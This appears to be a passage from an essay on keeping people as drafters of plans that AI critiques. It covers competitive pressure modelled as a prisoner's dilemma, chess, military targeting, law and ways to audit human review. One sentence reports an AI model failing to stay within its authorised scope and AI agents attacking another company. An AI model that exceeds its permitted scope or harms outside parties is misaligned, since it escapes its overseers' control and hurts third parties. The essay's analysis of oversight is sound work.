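A person can also write a short plan while the AI writes a full one, then compare them. The short plan needs only her main approach, how she ranks her goals, and the facts that would change her mind. Before looking at the AI's plan for the patient with asthma, an anaesthetist might write "thiopental, because it acts fast; worried about his airways and blood volume". When she then reads "ketamine", she knows there was a choice and can ask why the AI chose differently.

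If the sketch takes five minutes, the comparison two minutes and the review five, she spends 12 minutes on each plan and could finish nearly five usable plans an hour. That is about twice as many as with human drafting and about half as many as with a quick review. The saving disappears if she feels obliged to turn the sketch into a full plan.

The evidence for sketching is indirect and mixed. Going first may have made the pilots in Layton and colleagues' study more cautious, but it did not measurably help the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study, where the AI copied the doctors. To keep the AI from copying the anaesthetist too, the hospital should save the AI's plan before giving it her sketch.

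Even then, agreement can be misleading. Suppose she chooses the wrong drug in 20 per cent of cases and the AI in 10 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 2 per cent. If both learned from the same outdated guideline, both could be wrong in as many as 10 per cent, and she would take the match as reassurance each time. When they disagree, she may defend her sketch against a sound objection, as the Kenyan clinical officers often did. After a few hundred cases, she may also start writing down whatever she expects the AI to propose.

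A sketch made before reading the AI's plan preserves part of an author's knowledge and gives her an alternative if that plan is bad. It also makes her responsibility clearer, since investigators can see what she thought beforehand. But if she adopts the AI's version, the sketch does not protect her from selection pressure.

### The alternatives compared

The times below continue the earlier example, in which human drafting took 24 minutes per plan. They are assumptions and not measurements.

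| What the person does | Human time per plan | Protection it keeps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews a finished AI plan | 5 minutes | Clear responsibility, if she has time to read; power to amend, if she has the knowledge | Volume grows and she approves without reading; she misses omissions |
| Reviews it with mechanical checks | 2 minutes, plus building the checks | The same as review, with better detection of expected faults | The check covers the wrong question, or the AI finds its gaps |
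| Chooses among three AI plans | 8 minutes | Some knowledge of the alternatives; more power to refuse | The plans are near-copies, share a mistake or steer her to one choice |
| Writes the goal and constraints | 15 minutes, including review | Control over the ends; limits on what the AI can offer | She leaves out a constraint that she never thought to state |
| Sketches a plan, then compares | 12 minutes, including review | Part of an author's knowledge; an alternative of her own; clearer responsibility | She clings to her sketch, writes it carelessly or mistakes agreement for proof |

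## Would organisations keep human drafting while rivals give it up?

Most organisations would probably give up human drafting where faster planning wins customers or helps defeat enemies, and where others would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. An organisation that gains little from a faster plan, or that would suffer the harm itself, can keep human drafting even if its rivals don't.

In about 20 years, chess players went from choosing their own moves to relying on engines (chess programs) for nearly all of them. Law slows this change in other fields, but the EU's AI Act and California's ban on AI-only firing decisions protect people's role in overseeing or deciding, not in proposing plans. Rivals could agree to keep human drafting, but they would struggle to enforce the agreement because an outsider can rarely tell who wrote a plan.

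### Why the slow step disappears

According to the competitive argument, organisations that remove the slow human step will beat those that keep it, so none can keep it for long. The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the fullest early version in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested building AI as a tool that recommends actions and leaves people to take them. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car.

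Gwern's economic case rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. Firms that compete over fractions of a second therefore keep people out of the process, even though this makes mistakes harder to stop. In 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

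A tool in Karnofsky's sense, such as Google Maps, already drafts the plan. Human drafting gives the machine less to do than such a tool does, and slows the process more. In the earlier example, AI drafting makes a planner four times as fast. If her employer then drops the five-minute review, her time per plan falls from six minutes to one, a further six-fold gain. So competitive pressure continues after the AI starts drafting, and a firm that gives up human drafting to keep up with its rivals may soon have to decide whether to give up review as well.

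Gwern also argues that AIs that act will become more intelligent than AIs that only advise, because they can choose what data to gather and how long to think. He adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to only give advice. Similarly, an organisation that can let an AI either draft or criticise should do at least as well as one that always has people draft. But it has to know which plans to trust the AI with. Gwern's proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and managers usually don't have that much data about rare disasters.

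He concedes that regulation, fear of very bad outcomes and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop adoption, "but the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, similarly argues that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100 a year. If both keep human drafting or both switch to AI drafting, each earns 50. If only one switches, it works faster and takes 20 of the other's business. AI drafting also adds a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that costs the firm using it 1,000, or 10 a year on average. Each cell below gives Firm A's yearly result and then Firm B's.

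| | Firm B keeps human drafting | Firm B switches |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps human drafting | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| Firm A switches | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Giving up human drafting leaves each firm 10 better off whatever the other does, so both give it up and earn 40, although they would have earned 50 if both had kept it.

In this game a firm switches whenever the business it would gain is worth more than its own share of the expected damage. The result changes with the numbers:

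| Business gained by speed | Cost of a disaster | Who pays | Firm's own expected cost | Result | Each firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | The firm | 10 | Both switch | 40 |
| 5 | 1,000 | The firm | 10 | Both keep human drafting | 50 |
| 20 | 5,000 | The firm | 50 | Both keep human drafting | 50 |
| 20 | 5,000 | The firm pays a fifth, the public the rest | 10 | Both switch | 40 |
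| 20 | 3,000 | The firm and its rival pay half each | 15 | Both switch | 20 |

A disaster that costs 5,000 deters both firms if they have to pay for it, but not if the public pays four-fifths. In that case, together they cause expected damage of 100 a year, as much as the whole market is worth, and pay only 20. The firms do worst when each disaster also hurts the rival, as it might if an accident turned customers against the whole industry.

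A firm also cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth 500, a 1 per cent annual chance of ruin costs it 5 a year on average, whether the disaster causes 500 or 500,000 in damage. So the firm has no extra reason to be careful with the plans that could do the most harm.

The game leaves out savings. If AI drafting also saved each firm 15 a year in wages, both would earn 55 after switching in the first case, and neither would want an agreement to stop using it. The game also assumes that firms win business by drafting plans faster. A care home does not lose residents to competitors by taking longer to write an evacuation plan. Such organisations may still switch to save money, but competition does not force them to.

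### Twenty years of chess

Computers have already overtaken people at chess. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer, and they drew 3–3. Players in such matches typically drafted a plan themselves, used the computer to check candidate moves for blunders, and then decided.

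In June 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, using three ordinary computers, won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster with a strong human colleague and computers of their own. Some of the amateurs' opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher than they were, so their advantage was presumably their skill in using the engines.

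By then the human role had already changed. According to Gwern, players went from choosing most moves themselves to picking among several that the engine suggested. From about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes just a click on the wrong square. That date may be a little early, because *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that a human-computer team still won a two-month, 30-player event that year. In 2017 an engine playing alone won a similar tournament, and the best human-computer team came third. One tournament is weak evidence, but engines have improved a great deal since. *Man and machine* (The Spectator, 2025) reports that in May 2025 an engine beat the world number two, Hikaru Nakamura, 14–2 in fast online games, although it started each one without a knight.

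Correspondence chess is a better test of what people add. Players have days to think about a move, so human slowness hardly matters, and the rules allow them to use chess engines. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd with only two more wins than losses, one of those wins the result of a clerical error. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that by November 2025 about 98 per cent of games in many tournaments ended in draws.

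In 2017, Jon Edwards could still win chess games by finding moves that engines undervalued. He calls one of them "human inspired and computer confirmed", which fairly describes human drafting at its best. He says that new neural-network engines closed most of that gap within about two years. When he checked his old games with them, almost all contained serious errors. He thinks the main hope for human players is slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, where a plan may take dozens of moves to succeed.

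The draws suggest that a player can now rarely add enough to beat a rival with the same engines. They do not prove that people add nothing, because two good players may add equally useful ideas, and chess played without mistakes probably ends in a draw anyway.

Chess also lacks most of what might slow the change elsewhere. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, bad moves don't lead to lawsuits, and a player who loses a game gives up only a point. In the two-firm game, this is like setting the loss from a disaster to zero, so players switch as soon as the engine gives them any advantage. A hospital may take longer to switch, or may switch only partway.

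### How far have companies and armies gone?

Software companies have moved quickly to have AI write code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic states in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

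Both companies sell AI for programming and measured their own use of it. Their figures also don't show who planned the work, since an engineer may decide how a feature should work and leave the AI to write it. Anthropic's own rating that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research is closer to a measure of planning, and is much lower. Programmers can also reverse most mistakes easily, so switching is less risky for them than for most planners. In the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review also declined after management demanded more output, which fits the prediction that the pressure moves on to the reviewer.

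Armed forces have stronger reasons to hurry and more to lose. The DASH experiments measured AI's speed on simulated problems. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, describes the pace of a real war. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. The Maven system combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, with Anthropic's Claude added as a reasoning layer. The US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI had helped shorten some processes from hours or days to seconds.

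These numbers do not show that the military had to give up human drafting. At 24 minutes each, planning the first day's 1,000 strikes would have taken 400 hours, which about 50 people could do in one eight-hour shift. A large military could find that many planners, and they had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. Delay is a bigger problem than staffing. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Extra planners could not make up for a 20-minute wait if a missile battery had just switched on its radar.

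Brennan writes about targeting and intelligence rather than who drafted whole plans of attack, but in the process she describes, a machine recommends targets and people judge its recommendations. She warns that analysts must still know when to question the machine, which is a reviewer's skill.

### Who must decide, by law?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. None of these tasks requires a person to write anything first.

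The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. In general, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even here, people check the machine's proposal instead of making their own. The Act exempts purely military systems, where a bad plan can do some of the worst damage. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

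California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions also concerns the decision, so an AI could recommend a dismissal and draft the case for it as long as a person made the decision. Under both laws, a business can have AI write its plans and a person approve them. Competition pushes businesses towards this arrangement because it is the fastest the law allows.

Professional bodies take a similar position. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" physicians' decision-making, which a physician could satisfy by reviewing an AI's treatment plan. Some doctors doubt that even review helps. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises a *JAMA* essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct it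 will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

Emanuel and his co-authors rely partly on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and acknowledge that most of the medical evidence comes from simulations. One member of Emanuel's team runs an AI health company, and another has investments in it and in OpenAI. But they also name three barriers that have little to do with how good the AI is: liability, regulation, and rules on what insurers and governments will pay for. A hospital that cannot charge for an AI's unsupervised work has a reason to keep a physician involved, though not to have her write the first plan.

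Liability can slow or speed up the switch to AI drafting, depending on who bears it. A hospital has more reason to switch if courts hold the physician who signed the plan responsible for an AI's mistakes, and more reason to be careful if they hold the hospital responsible, because it then bears a larger share of the expected damage.

### Does responsibility make doctors more careful?

Making physicians fully responsible might still protect patients if it made them check more carefully. Liu and Wu tested this in an online experiment with 96 licensed physicians (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 2026). Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, then saw the diagnosis and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

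Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups. One group received no special instructions about responsibility, another read that they were fully responsible, and a third read that responsibility was shared equally. In the fourth group, the program raised the question of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
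|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Prompts at disagreements | 71.7% | 4 points |

Full responsibility made no measurable difference. The prompts at disagreements raised accuracy significantly. Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered accuracy, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and it clearly made physicians' confidence match their accuracy less well. Physicians in the shared-responsibility and prompted groups changed their answers more often than the others, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain why the prompts worked. The prompts may have helped physicians tell which of the AI's suggestions to accept.

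The trial had only 24 physicians in each group, so the 12.5-point gain from prompts could be much smaller in practice, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 points. Nobody faced a real patient or lawsuit, and a threat on a screen is weaker than the prospect of losing a licence. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might start ignoring the prompts over time. Everyone made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the trial does not show whether responsibility works differently for people who only review. But it weakens the assumption that a reviewer will check properly because she is legally liable for mistakes.

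### Could rivals agree to hold back?

Two firms in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain from a binding agreement. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for something like this among AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should pace development, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. In October, current and recently departed staff of AI companies took their concerns to a New York City Council hearing.

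These calls concern how fast companies develop AI, not who drafts plans, but the companies' choices fit the game. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators, which need not slow it down much, but left the pace of development to coordination. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. OpenAI, however, shelved a planned model in September after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. It acted without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI had already had to answer for its agents' attack on another company that summer, so it had reason to expect that it would bear the consequences of another failure itself.

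An agreement can also hold without a court to enforce it if each side can quickly detect and punish cheating. Suppose the two firms in the first version of the game both promise to keep human drafting for ten years. A firm that secretly switches earns 60 a year instead of 50 until its rival finds out and switches too, after which both earn 40. Cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than five years. But if a firm could win the whole market with a one-year lead, later punishment would not deter it.

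### What could an outsider check?

An organisation's output can reveal that it is secretly using AI to draft plans. If each plan takes a person 24 minutes, five planners can finish at most 12.5 an hour, so a team of five that delivers 50 an hour is not writing them all. This test is useful because speed is the main reason to cheat, but it fails when an organisation makes only a few plans or uses AI mainly to improve their quality.

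An inspector could ask for the document's editing history, but that wouldn't reveal whether someone had retyped an AI's plan. A stricter method would have planners write their drafts in a supervised room with no access to AI, then give the inspector a sealed copy before the critic sees the draft. Chess organisers do something similar when they search players for phones at ordinary tournaments, where the rules ban engines. The method could work for a few very dangerous plans each year, but it would be too slow and expensive for a hospital's daily work. A planner might also memorise an AI's suggestion before entering the room.

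Evaluators working inside a company could read the records of what people asked its AI to do, but they would often find it hard to tell whether a person or the AI had drafted a plan. A planner might submit two lines of an evacuation plan, ask for criticism, and receive a complete plan in reply. This would follow the letter of an agreement that humans propose and AI criticises, even though the AI wrote nearly all of the plan. Measuring the company's use of computing power would not help either, since an AI can use as much to criticise a plan as to write one.

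An outsider can check how carefully people review plans more easily than who drafted them. An inspector can slip faulty plans in among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. She can also compare the number of approvals with the hours reviewers worked, and ask a reviewer to explain a plan he signed the day before. Rivals who want an enforceable agreement may therefore have to settle for rules on review, and let each organisation choose who writes its plans.
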